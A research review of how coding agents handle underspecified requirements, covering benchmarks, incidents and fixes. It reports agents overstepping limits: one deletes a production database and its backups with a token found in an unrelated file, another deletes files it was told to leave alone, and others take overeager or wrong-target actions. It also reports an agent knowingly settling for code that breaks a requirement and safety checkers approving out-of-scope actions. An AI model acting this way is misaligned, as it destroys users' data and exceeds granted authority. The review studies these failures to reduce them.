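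Some of these "explained correctly" failures may still be gaps in understanding. The assessment questions name a topic, so an agent might work out the right refund rule when asked about refunds, even if it hadn't considered refunds while building.

Others are plain mistakes in the code. In one task, GPT-5.6 Luna wrote in its explanation that the program should raise an error if its historical data was malformed, and return empty results if the history was valid and empty. But its code first converted the data to a list, which turned an invalid empty dictionary into a valid empty list. The program therefore returned empty results instead of raising an error. In another task, Luna's explanation left out what a filter should do when nothing matches, but its program handled that case correctly.

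In *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents*, Wang and Zhang (2026) describe a third kind of failure, between misunderstanding and error, in which agents consider a choice that meets a requirement and then settle for one that doesn't. One task asked for a function that repairs the failed fields of a record with new data "while preserving structured fields", meaning those that were already fine. The model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, first planned to apply the new data only to the failed fields. But to keep some old error messages, which nobody had requested, it merged all the new data into the record, where it could overwrite good fields. In its reasoning, the model called this "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable". The program failed two of 69 tests, so it failed the task.

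Wang and Zhang sort the agents' reasons for choosing to break a requirement into four kinds: the requirement could mean something else, the awkward case won't arise, a weaker version is good enough, or the requirement conflicts with another. Asked about such choices just before coding, GPT-5.6 Luna reported at least one in 61 of 113 tasks and DeepSeek V4 Flash in 105. Some agents were still undecided when they reported these choices, so they probably broke fewer requirements than they reported.

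The wording of that request mattered. The researchers posed as the maintainers who had written the task and asked for advice on revising it. They then admitted the pretence and told the agent to check each reported choice against the task. This raised Luna's success rate from 44% to 50%, averaged over four runs. In a single run, asking Luna to look for mistakes in its plan gave 44%, about the same as doing nothing. Luna had already accepted its reasons for these choices, so it didn't regard them as mistakes.

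### More answers without better programs

Getting more information doesn't always produce a better program. In *ICAE-Bench*, Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) wrote detailed specifications of what 480 open-source projects in 12 programming languages do. They then cut each specification down to a short, vague request like one a non-technical manager might send. On average, the request was about 4% as long as the specification. The agent had to build the program from scratch and could ask a simulated user up to 16 questions. The user could reply only from stored records of the missing details, giving at most three details per reply. Here too, the agent had instructions to ask before coding.

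| Model | Missing details recovered | Test cases passed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69.6% | 38.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 73.7% | 37.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3% | 27.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 63.9% | 26.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.7% | 21.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 44.3% | 0.8% |

The best score, 38.2%, is the share of test cases the model got right, so it isn't comparable with the 67% of whole tasks that GPT-6 Astra delivered. No model got every case right in more than 13 of the 480 programs. The models are also older than those in SWE-Clar, and the projects are large, averaging about 36,000 lines of code.

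GPT-5.5 recovered the most details but scored a point below Claude Opus 4.8. This is weak evidence on its own, because the gap is small and GPT-5.5 led on both measures in a subset of 50 smaller projects. Peng and colleagues got better evidence from experiments on that subset, in which they kept GLM-5.1 as the coding model and changed one thing at a time.

| Condition | Missing details recovered | Test cases passed |
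|---|---|---|
| 8 questions allowed | 57.9% | 22.9% |
| 16 questions allowed (standard) | 63.8% | 37.4% |
| 24 questions allowed | 71.4% | 34.4% |
| 16 questions, different model as the user | 75.2% | 27.4% |
| 16 questions, plus ready-to-run examples | 61.2% | 61.8% |

Increasing the number of questions from eight to 16 helped a great deal, but increasing it to 24 recovered more details without further improvement. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the simulated user, the agent recovered three quarters of the details but did worse than in the standard condition. Similarly, GPT-5.5 recovered slightly more details in the OpenHands harness than in Claude Code (77% against 73%) but passed far fewer cases (32% against 53%).

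Files of example inputs and outputs produced by far the largest gain. The agent could have obtained the same examples by asking, but having them as files let it run them at once and see where its program went wrong. The improvement extended to test cases that weren't among the examples. Some of the improvement probably came from the format, since the agent also had to write its own test script and print results in an exact form. MiniMax-M2.5 never produced the script for 189 of the 480 projects, a failure that more information about the product would not have fixed.

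The six models were also given all the missing details before the work began, as a list of questions and answers after the short request. Four of them still passed fewer cases than with the original specification. A judge model had found the two versions equivalent in content for all 50 projects, so these four probably did worse because the details were scattered across the answers instead of organised in one document. An agent might recover some of this loss by rewriting the client's answers as a single specification, with a check for each point, before coding.

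Agents had similar trouble in *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026), where a simulated user introduced requirements one at a time and inspected the code in between. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 51% of 75 tasks when it had the full specification at the start and 27% when the requirements arrived gradually. GPT-5.5 fell from 48% to 25%. Raghavendra and colleagues had a model label what went wrong in 287 failed runs. Technical errors and forgotten requirements each made up about a third of the labels, misunderstandings or bad assumptions made up 14%, and requirements that the user had never mentioned made up only 12%.

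### Requirements that nobody states

In many projects the agent has no client to question and must work out unstated requirements from the code. *SWE-RPG* (Zhou, Chong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 163 real bug reports and feature requests from 31 Python and Java projects. The agent received the project's code and the original text of the report or request, which averaged about 300 words.

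One report concerns OpenRefine, a program for cleaning data. When it imports tab-separated files, it strips spaces from the ends of fields even if the user has switched that off. The report doesn't mention that imports of comma-separated files must keep working as before. A developer who knew the code would take that for granted, but an agent could easily break those imports by changing code that both kinds share.

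To list such requirements, Zhou and colleagues first asked ten experienced engineers what information they need before starting work and which omissions cause the most errors. They used the answers to define six categories: what the change should do, business rules, technical context, interfaces, code structure and naming, and details of the data. A language model then compared each report with the change the project's developers eventually made and listed what the report had left implicit. Two of the researchers reviewed every item. Each task had 4.5 items on average.

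Some of these items may not be recoverable. The language model could see the developers' finished change, but the agent couldn't. If the developers chose one of several reasonable names or structures, the old code may contain no hint of which one, and the agent would need to ask a person.

The team ran six models in three harnesses, twice on each task, and used another model to judge which items each agent had taken into account. In all three harnesses, agents did best on the purpose and scope of the change. In Codex, they covered only 42.0% of the items on code structure and 41.9% of those on data details. In Claude Code, they did worst on code structure, covering 54.2% of the items.

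The agents often identified where to make a change but missed the constraints and checks that applied to it. In Claude Code, they identified 80% of the places to edit but only 42% of the constraints and checks that a good plan would have included. These figures may partly measure how much an agent writes down. In OpenCode, the agents scored lowest on every part of the plan (44% of places and 25% of constraints and checks), yet they solved slightly more tasks than in the other two harnesses.

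On average, the agents solved 31.5% of the tasks, and the best pairing, Kimi K3 in OpenCode, solved 49.7%. Zhou and colleagues had the judge assign each failed run to the first stage that went wrong. Depending on the model and harness, 24.5% to 46.0% of all runs failed because the agent missed a requirement. Across all pairings, 46.7% of runs failed at the requirements or planning stage, which is 68% of the failures. Between 5.5% and 17.8% of runs failed because of planning errors, so missed requirements must have caused about 42% to 60% of the failures.

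The judge's labels agreed with human reviewers in 46 of 50 sampled runs. However, the share of runs with missed requirements depends heavily on the harness. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved about 40% of tasks in both Codex and Claude Code, but missed requirements accounted for 26% of its runs in Codex and 41% in Claude Code.

### Information or implementation?

Zhou and colleagues say the main bottleneck is unstated requirements, while Peng and colleagues say it is turning answers into working code. Li and colleagues found substantial losses from both. The three tests count failures differently, so the findings disagree less than they seem to.

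Suppose an agent overlooks the rule about comma-separated files and also makes a coding error that would have caused the task to fail anyway. SWE-RPG counts this as a requirements failure because the oversight came first. The comparison by Li and colleagues would count it as an implementation failure because the agent would fail even with complete requirements. SWE-RPG therefore tends to overstate the role of missing information, while the comparison tends to understate it. Their estimates are still close, at 42% to 60% of failures in SWE-RPG and about half in the comparison, although the tasks and models differ.

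The ICAE-Bench result is compatible with both. Its agents usually recovered more than half of the missing details, and beyond that point, an agent's ability to organise and test what it had mattered more than extra details. In the standard set-up, GLM-5.1 gained 14 percentage points going from eight questions to 16, and lost three going from 16 to 24.

The balance also depends on how much the user writes at the start. A 300-word bug report is longer than what many people type to a coding agent. *RealSWE* (2026) rewrites such tasks as realistic requests and found that this can substantially change how well agents perform. It also found that describing the desired behaviour and the reason for it is particularly valuable. If the requests in SWE-RPG were shorter, missing information would presumably cause a larger share of the failures.

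A simple, direct test would be to add the unstated requirements to the bug reports in SWE-RPG, run the same agents again and count how many more tasks they solve. The increase would show how much the missing requirements had reduced the agents' success, without requiring a judge to decide which mistake came first.

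## What damage can a coding agent's wrong guess do to running systems?

A coding agent with access to live systems can destroy a company's data within seconds if it guesses wrong. When an agent misreads the requirements for a new program, tests or a reviewer may catch the error before anyone relies on the result, but a wrong guess on a live system may go unnoticed until the data is gone. In a July 2026 test of operations tasks, agents acted on the wrong thing or went too far in more than half of the runs in which they acted. Stating the task's target and limits prevents many of these errors, though agents have also overstepped limits users had stated.

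### Deleted databases and files

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's production database, the one its customers use, along with its backups. The agent did this in nine seconds, with one request to the hosting company Railway. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane, identifies the agent as Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

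The agent had been doing a routine task in staging. According to a summary on bubbles.town, it hit a problem with a credential and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It then found a token, which works like a password for programs, in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but Railway also accepted it for deleting production storage and didn't ask for confirmation. The backups were on the same volume. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"* adds that the company eventually recovered the data and warns that some details come from the chatbot's own report.

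Ji and colleagues treat this as a case of unstated scope, because the user meant the staging system but the instruction didn't restrict the agent to it. Unstated scope may not fully explain what happened, since the agent may also have had general rules against what it did. Crane, who posted his account as lifeof_jer, writes that the agent afterwards listed the safety rules it had broken. The list is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model can write a plausible explanation without any record of the cause.

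In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one and destroyed it. Backups restored only part of the data, according to Antipov (2026) in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame").

In other cases, the user had stated the limit. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) ("I broke something") describes a developer who told Claude Code to copy some files, correct and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. The first ten jobs went well. In the eleventh, the agent had to rebuild the test copy, which contained 614 folders that were links to the developer's working files. The agent didn't recognise the links and followed them while deleting the old copy. In under two minutes, it deleted about 48,000 working files, along with some 7,300 that it was supposed to delete. It also destroyed the stored versions needed to restore the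 working files.

Ji and colleagues cite a 2025 incident in which an agent from the coding platform Replit reportedly ran destructive commands during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, report a loss of more than 1,200 records.

Asking the user first would probably have prevented the PocketOS deletion, because the user would have said no. It is less clear what the agent with the linked folders could have asked, since the developer had already told it to leave the originals alone, but it needed to check what the folders were. Reports of deleted data therefore can't be used to measure how much harm underspecified instructions cause. That requires an experiment in which only the instruction changes.

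### One task in 32 wordings

Ji and colleagues built such an experiment, UnderSpecBench, from 69 operations tasks, including deleting a temporary branch, rolling back a release and silencing an alert. Each task draws on a documented incident, a known security flaw or a tool's documentation. The researchers wrote one fully explicit instruction per task by hand, then substituted phrases to produce 31 others. They varied

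- clarity of intent, in four steps, by removing context about the desired action and adding hints of a production setting,
- certainty of target, in four steps, from a unique name to a phrase such as "the old one" that fits several objects, and
- blast radius, in two steps, by placing the operation either on a contained system or on a shared or production one.

That makes 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 wordings per task and 2,208 instructions in all. The three properties correspond to the action, the object and the environment, which are three of the four things a US access control standard requires for any decision about whether to allow an action. The fourth, the identity of whoever is acting, stays the same throughout.

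One task is to delete a temporary branch from a remote repository, the server copy of a project's code. The wordings below are invented to fit the definitions.

| Version | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Fully explicit | "Delete the remote branch tmp/alex-login in the shop project's test repository." |
| Target less certain | "Delete Alex's temporary branch in the shop project's test repository." |
| Target unclear | "Delete the old one in the shop project's test repository." |
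| Intent unclear as well | "We release tonight. Sort out the old one in the shop project's test repository." |
| Larger blast radius as well | "We release tonight. Sort out the old one in the repository every team deploys from." |

The repository contains the same branches each time, and the right answer is always tmp/alex-login. An agent that receives the last version cannot work that out, so it has to ask, stop or guess.

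### Checking what changed

Software rebuilds the environment before each run, in a container cut off from other systems. After the run, it compares the files, the commands and the state of any services with how they were at the start. For each task, the researchers had listed the objects the agent should change and those it must leave alone. The comparison answers three yes-or-no questions:

- Intended: did the agent perform the right action on the right object?
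- Wrong target: did it act on any other object?
- Overscope: did it go beyond the authorised area, or use a broader or more destructive command than necessary?

A run is a safe success if the first answer is yes and the other two are no. An agent that deletes only tmp/alex-login meets this standard. One that deletes another person's branch instead acts on the wrong target. One that deletes every temporary branch performs the intended action, but the other two answers are also yes.

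The agents use real versions of lightweight tools such as Git. For services too large to run in a container, the researchers wrote imitations that accept the same commands and return the same messages. They used a language model only to sort runs in which the agent took no action into questions, refusals, and other endings, such as a plan or a trial run. A person who checked 100 of these labels agreed with 85 and found seven cases unclear.

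### What the agents did

The researchers tested five combinations of three models and three harnesses. The table gives shares of all runs, except in the fourth column, which gives shares of the runs in which the agent acted. "Crossed a boundary" means wrong target, overscope or both.

| Harness and model | Safe success | Crossed a boundary | Crossed a boundary, if it acted | Asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
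| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 27.9% | 58% | 38.3% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 32.2% | 56% | 10.5% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8% | 46.3% | 56% | 1.7% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 27.0% | 56% | 44.5% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 32.6% | 68% | 31.8% |

The agent crossed a boundary in 27% to 46% of all runs, and in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which it acted. The paper's abstract gives the second range as a share "of runs", without that restriction. Both ranges depend on the mix of instructions. Only a quarter of the wordings name the target exactly, and real users may do so more or less often.

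DeepSeek-v4 acted in 83% of runs, so it had the highest counts of both safe successes and violations. It would have ranked first in a test that counted only completed tasks.

The next table compares results for the clearest and vaguest wordings, or for the smaller and larger blast radius. The last three columns are shares of runs in which the agent acted.

| What varied | Acted | Safe success | Wrong target | Overscope |
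|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty of target | 70.9% → 59.5% | 67.9% → 8.6% | 9.6% → 75.1% | 31.4% → 87.0% |
| Clarity of intent | 72.3% → 58.5% | 50.9% → 29.4% | 31.9% → 50.4% | 47.3% → 66.3% |
| Blast radius | 65.5% → 64.0% | 42.4% → 43.0% | 37.3% → 37.6% | 54.9% → 54.3% |

The fall in safe successes from 67.9% to 8.6% is unsurprising, because an instruction with the vaguest target doesn't contain the information needed to succeed, and any agent that acts on it will usually be wrong. But the agents can be faulted for still acting in 59.5% of those runs. When the two columns are combined, boundary violations rise from about 23% of all runs with a named target to about 54% with the vaguest one.

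Agents coped better with unclear intent. If the instruction named a unique object, they could often work out what to do with it.

Even when instructions named the target most clearly, the agents crossed a boundary in 32% of the runs in which they acted, mostly by using too broad a command or leaving the authorised area. Some of those instructions left the intent unclear, which may partly explain the rate.

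The pooled rates also overstate how often the agents acted on average. DeepSeek-v4 contributed more runs than the others, which raises the overall rate to about 65%. The unweighted average of the five combinations is 57%.

### Danger without a missing fact

Claude Haiku 4.5 and the other models asked more often as the target became less clear, but hardly more often as the stakes rose. Ji and colleagues attribute this to what the agent can see. If the user says "delete the old branch" and there are four old branches, the agent can list them and ask which one they mean. A warning that every team uses the repository doesn't point to a missing detail, so it gives the agent no particular question to ask.

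As instructions became less clear, Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code asked for clarification in 30%, 34% and then 63% of runs, but at the vaguest level it asked in only 50%. Ji and colleagues suggest that a very vague instruction gives the agent nothing concrete to ask about, so it guesses or stops.

Under the cost rule, a larger blast radius should prompt more questions, even though it doesn't make the instruction any less specific. The agents mostly ignored blast radius, but not entirely. Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code asked in 42.0% of runs with a small blast radius and 47.1% with a large one, which the paper describes as flat. Codex-5.1-mini in OpenCode acted 5 percentage points less often when the stakes were higher. The experiment may understate the agents' caution because only the instruction changed, so an agent that inspected the supposedly shared system found the same things as in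 the contained one.

### What the harness changes

Codex-5.1-mini asked a question in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's Codex harness but in 10.5% in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after a plan or trial run. Ji and colleagues suspect that the Codex harness makes asking an obvious option, perhaps through a dedicated tool, and they advise users to choose a harness with such a tool. They attribute the tendency to ask mainly to the model, whereas in AM-Bench the harness mattered more.

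The results don't show that asking more questions made the system safer. Codex-5.1-mini crossed a boundary at nearly the same rate in Codex (32.6% of runs) and OpenCode (32.2%). The extra questions came with fewer safe successes and fewer trial runs. This is partly due to the scoring, which counted a run that ended with a question as one without action. Some of those runs would have succeeded if a user had answered. But the model evidently didn't ask questions in the runs where it was about to do damage.

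Qu and colleagues found that the harness had a much larger effect on harm itself. They studied "overeager" actions, in which an agent does its job but also does things the user never authorised. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder that holds two junk files, two project files and the only copy of some production credentials. Three of the four agent products they tried deleted the credentials. Across 500 scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the harness. The lowest rates came from OpenHands, which pauses to ask whether to continue.

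The score ignores whether the agent finished the task, so an agent that stopped early would get a perfect score. The researchers also included only scenarios in which a reckless agent would do more harm than a careful one. *SNARE* (2026) likewise searched for situations that provoke overeager behaviour, and found it in about one in five harmless-looking tasks. Neither figure is an estimate of how often agents overstep in ordinary work.

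### Single objects and shared controls

The type of system made a large difference in UnderSpecBench. Some tasks change one self-contained object, such as a branch, a ticket or an old build file. Others change settings that many services share, such as those that route web traffic, allocate computing capacity or trigger alerts. To silence one known alert, for example, the agent may have to edit settings that also cover other services.

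| Type of system | Overscope | Safe success |
|---|---|---|
| Seven areas with self-contained objects | 14–38% | 24–35% |
| Deployment and traffic control | 60% | 17% |
| Infrastructure, capacity and monitoring | 77% | 13% |

Ji and colleagues conclude that the structure of the system determines how far a mistake spreads. That is plausible, but their comparison between systems is less controlled than their comparison between wordings, because the tasks also differ in other ways. The shared systems are also the most likely to need imitation software and a debatable judgement about the smallest sufficient change. The paper is also inconsistent about how much evidence there is, listing seven tasks on infrastructure, capacity and monitoring but later giving the number as only three.

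If the conclusion holds, the agents were least reliable where their mistakes could do other people the most harm. A developer can act on that without waiting for better models, by letting an agent tidy build files unattended but not change traffic settings.

### Newer models and realistic conditions

Two of the three models in UnderSpecBench are small, and all three are several releases old. The agents also ran without user confirmation. This setup is somewhat realistic, since a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts switched off, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

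Each task has only one accepted action, so an agent gets no credit for a sensible alternative. The tasks also leave out the colleagues, past conversations and naming habits that help real operators tell which object someone means. Both limits would tend to make the rates higher than in everyday use, although Ji and colleagues call them a "lower-bound stress test".

In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 128 operations tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. The requests identified their targets in four ways. Some named the target, some referred to one ticket (a record of a piece of work), some gave a range of tickets, and the vaguest gave a range without the word "my", so they didn't limit the agent to the user's own objects. The table gives the share of requests in which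 the agent tried to change something out of scope.

| How the request identified the target | Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Codex, GPT-5.5 | Qwen Code, Qwen 3.7 Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| By name | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| One ticket | 6% | 44% | 22% |
| Range of tickets | 38% | 63% | 34% |
| Range of tickets, no "my" | 31% | 75% | 31% |

Each percentage comes from only 32 requests, but the pattern matches that of the older models. Current agents often touch things they shouldn't when they have to infer the target, but almost never do when the user names it.

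As in AM-Bench, some of the scoring is harsh. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that was not in the request or anything else the agent had read. An agent told to delete the old files for a range of tickets could not know that it should keep a colleague's files. It could have asked, though, and deleting the files harms the colleague even if the guess was reasonable.

### Stating the target and the limits

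Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request, limiting the agent to a particular environment, owner and part of the software. For example, the agent could be allowed to delete only files in the development environment that belonged to the user Alex and to the login component. None of the three agents tried to act outside these limits in 384 new runs.

Those sentences came from the answer key, so the result shows what happens when the user states exactly the right limits. Still, the researchers needed only eight different sentences for all 128 tasks, so a team could write a similar set once and keep it in the agent's standing instructions.

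Qu and colleagues found the same effect when they removed the statement of what the user had authorised. The share of Claude Code runs with overeager actions rose from zero to 17.1%. They treat this as a problem for test designers, because an agent that is told the limits doesn't have to infer them. For users, stating the limits is an easy way to reduce such actions.

Stating limits works only if the user knows what they are, and the people who leave them out may be the ones who haven't thought about them. Stated limits also don't help when the agent is wrong about the facts, as happened to the developer with the 614 linked folders.

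### Asking the user to confirm

*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) reproduces a typical harness rule that lets an agent edit files and run tests freely but requires it to check with the user before deleting branches, dropping database tables or changing shared infrastructure. The reason for the rule is that a pause does little harm compared with lost work.

That is true of one pause, but people stop reading the prompts when there are dozens, a problem Anthropic calls approval fatigue. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and by August the figure was 97%. A high approval rate doesn't prove inattention, because a careful user would also approve 97% of prompts if 97% were harmless.

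Anthropic commissioned a better test with 1,053 paid testers. During a coding session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so they may have been less careful than real developers. They were also less able to recognise a wrong target, such as a database the project needed. But the decline over a session suggests that frequent prompts make each one less useful.

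Users paid more attention to some questions than others, rejecting 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval compared with 3% of individual actions. Plans may simply contain more to disagree with. Even so, asking users about a few consequential decisions probably protects a system better than asking them to approve every command.

Anthropic's answer is auto mode, in which a second model approves or blocks actions in place of the user. In the experiment, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six that it missed. Auto mode became the default on several Claude Code plans in August and is now on all of them, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

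Automatic checkers do much worse with wrong guesses than with obviously dangerous commands. In Anthropic's earlier test on 52 real overeager actions, auto mode missed 17%. In those cases, it usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed change isn't consent to overwrite the shared history. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the checkers in three products approved 54% to 93% of out-of-scope actions. The samples didn't show that the checkers were any more likely to block these actions than authorised ones.

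A stronger checking model didn't fix this. For Codex, it approved 82 of 84 out-of-scope actions, compared with 77 for the usual model. For Claude Code, approvals fell from 10 of 24 to one, but only because the stronger model refused to give a verdict whenever it had to reason about an action, and Claude Code blocks an action when it gets no verdict. A checker without the missing information also has to guess. Giving the checkers the same sentence about scope that had helped the agents cut the share of out-of-scope actions they approved from 67–92% to 8–26%, and they also blocked fewer authorised actions.

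Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### Restricting what the agent can reach

Limits on permissions work even if the agent, the checker and the user all make a mistake. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that the damage an agent can do depends on its credentials, file access and network connections, and that a warning in the prompt removes none of these. The PocketOS agent could delete production storage because it found a token that allowed it. If the token had worked only for web addresses, or only in staging, the deletion would have failed with an error message.

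Teams may not notice that a coding agent has access to production databases until something goes wrong. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes three developers who had switched off approvals to save time while running agents on machines with credentials for production databases. Two of the agents deleted production tables. The tables were temporary and the developers had intended to rebuild them, so no harm followed, but nothing would have stopped the agents from deleting an important table.

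Permissions can also be too narrow. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites a company whose agents made poor decisions because they could see only part of the system. An agent that can't list the branches can't tell that "the old one" is ambiguous. Agents should therefore be able to read nearly everything but change little. Developers need to enforce this in the credentials or the service. Blocking a whole command-line tool would also stop harmless queries, and telling the agent to avoid one option would leave the destructive command available.

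Another approach is to run each command in a copy of the workspace first. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, do this and show a checker what the command changed, which led to fewer harmful outcomes than checking the command's text. This could expose a clean-up command that follows links into the user's own files, if the copy includes those files. It can't preview a deletion on another company's servers, because the trial runs without network access.

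The last protection for such systems is a backup the agent can't delete. PocketOS kept recent backups on the volume that the agent destroyed, so one request removed both. If PocketOS had kept a copy under separate credentials, the wrong guess would still have interrupted the rental firms' work, but PocketOS could have restored the data itself.

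## How can coding agents be made to ask better questions?

A coding agent's question is useful if the answer would change the code, the user can supply it, and the project's files don't already contain it. Developers can get agents to ask more such questions by training them to or by having a second agent look for gaps in the instructions. On shortened software issues, these two methods recovered most of the success that agents had lost because information was missing. A third method is to test, before asking, whether an answer would change the program. On short programming problems, this method found many more of the gaps but barely improved the finished code.

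### Which answers matter, and who has them

*Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, 2026) measures how much different kinds of missing information matter. The researchers examined 112 software issues that experts had marked as badly underspecified and sorted the missing information into six kinds. They then had GPT-5 rewrite 500 other issues, hiding one to three of these kinds in each rewrite. On a sample of 700 rewrites, a coding agent that couldn't ask questions solved 23.7%, compared with 43.8% when it had the full text.

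To find out which of the six kinds of information mattered most, the team trained a model to predict success from the information present. They then divided the credit among the kinds using Shapley values, which average how much the prediction changes when each kind is added to different combinations of the others. Error information, such as the message a program prints when it fails, got 34% of the credit. Implementation details got 18%, and the behaviour the user expected got about 10%.

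This ranking is tentative because the margins of error overlap. The paper is also inconsistent about how often users omit each kind of information. In a table, error information is missing from 65% of the 112 issues and expected behaviour from 33%, but in the text these figures are reversed. Vijayvargiya and colleagues argue that the details users most often omit aren't the ones that help most. If the table is right, error information is both the most often missing and the most valuable, which undermines that argument.

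The team also studied which questions users can answer, counting a question as answerable if the full issue contained the answer and the shortened one didn't. Answerable questions tended to be about something the user could see or do, such as "Which Python version?" or a request to run a command and share the output. Unanswerable ones were about the program's internal workings or called for a judgement, such as which version would be optimal. When a model asked more questions about an issue, a smaller share were answerable, and the success rate levelled off.

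### Rewarding relevant and answerable questions

The researchers used these findings to train CLARITI, a small model with 8 billion parameters that only writes questions. It reads the issue and writes all its questions before a separate agent starts coding. CLARITI first learned to imitate 3,000 examples, then trained by reinforcement learning on 1,000 more issues. Rewarding it for working code would have required a full coding run for every set of questions, so the team rewarded the questions themselves:

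reward = (non-redundancy + diversity + answerability + relevance) / 4.

Non-redundancy is the share of questions not already answered in the issue, diversity is the share that aren't generic or repetitive, and answerability is the share that can be answered from the full issue. Relevance is the average weight of the requested information, based on the Shapley values.

The software checks the terms in that order, and a set of questions that fails a check earns nothing. This prevents some easy tricks, such as earning credit for an answerable question by asking for an exit code that is already in the issue.

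The next table gives results for 250 shortened issues. The same agent wrote the code in every row.

| Source of the questions | Issues solved | Questions per issue |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 0 |
| CLARITI, trained on examples only | 24.2% | 1.5 |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI, fully trained | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| None needed, full issue supplied | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI's questions recovered 75% of the success lost through missing information, and GPT-5's recovered 69%. That is a difference of only three issues, so the two did about equally well, but CLARITI asked 41% fewer questions. CLARITI asked about error information in 26% of its questions, compared with 10% for GPT-5. When a user reported unwanted spaces in a PDF, CLARITI asked for screenshots of the right and wrong output. GPT-5 asked, among other things, whether the spaces came from a particular feature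 of the typesetting software, which few users would know. GPT-5 is an old model, and a current one might ask better questions without special training.

Even after training, only 37% of CLARITI's questions were answerable, about the same as for GPT-5.

Without the answerability term in the reward, the agent solved only 24.4% of the issues. Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude that unanswerable questions do harm by filling the coding agent's context with useless text. But something else must explain part of the drop, because 34% of that version's questions were answerable, the same share as for GPT-5 nano, whose questions led to a 29.6% success rate.

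CLARITI's reward also doesn't depend on whether the code already contains the answer to a question. The model sees only the issue, so it can't explore the project before asking. The better agents in the Ambig-SWE tests by Vijayvargiya and colleagues did explore the project first.

### A second agent that looks for gaps

Edwards and Schuster (2026), in *Ask or Assume?*, let the agent explore first and divided the work between two agents. The main agent reads the project and edits the code, while an "intent agent" follows the record of that work and looks for missing information. *CONTRA*, which uses the method as a baseline, describes the intent agent as reviewing each proposed action and requesting clarification when needed. The decision to ask therefore depends on a model's judgement of the request and the work so far.

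With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the OpenHands harness, the two agents solved 69.4% of a set of underspecified issues, compared with 61.2% for a single agent that could also ask questions. *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), a blog post about a revised version of the study, reports that the model solved 54.8% when it could not ask questions and 70.4% when given the full issues. The two-agent system therefore closed about 94% of the gap between those two rates, and the single agent closed 41%.

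According to Edwards and Schuster, their system asks little on simple tasks and more on complex ones. The blog's figures support this, since the issues on which it asked nothing were evidently the easier ones. The system asked questions on 68.8% of the issues, averaging three on each. It solved 76.9% of the rest, close to the 77.6% solved by an agent that couldn't ask, so not asking hardly lowered its success rate. On the issues where it did ask, the figures imply that questions raised the success rate from about 44% to 66%.

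Every issue lacked some information, though, so these figures don't measure how often the system would interrupt a user whose request was complete. How much it asks also depends on the model. With Kimi K2.6, it asked questions about 87% of the issues, nearly nine on each, and solved the same 69.4% overall.

Adding the second agent also made questions come earlier. With Claude, about 42% came early in the work and 43% in the middle. The single agent asked 44% of its questions late, when more of the code may already have depended on a guess.

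### Testing whether an answer would change the program

A more direct way to judge a question is to write the program that would follow from each answer and compare the results. A team at Peking University developed this approach after building *ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for clarifying questions. It contains 419 programming problems, each with one to three details deleted, such as the meaning of a symbol or the rule for breaking ties. Strong programming models weren't necessarily good at asking about the missing details. Extra reasoning improved the code but hardly helped the models notice what was missing, and performance fell sharply as more details were deleted.

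The team's method, CONTRA, needs no training. Suppose a user asks for a program that ranks players by score.

1. **Collect questions.** The model lists possible questions in several rounds. In each round, it generates some questions with the existing list in view and some without it, then merges duplicates. It stops after two rounds with nothing new, or at a fixed limit.
2. **Write two answers to each.** For "How should the program order players with equal scores?", the answers might be "alphabetically" and "in the order entered".
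3. **Remove irrelevant and settled questions.** To mark a question as settled, the model must cite the text that answers it.
4. **Compare programs.** The model writes three programs for each answer, and the software runs all six on at least seven shared inputs. An output counts only if at least two of the three programs for that answer produce it. The question survives if the two answers lead to different outputs on at least one input.
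5. **Ask.** The model picks one question at a time, up to five in total. After each reply, it reconsiders which of the remaining questions still need an answer.

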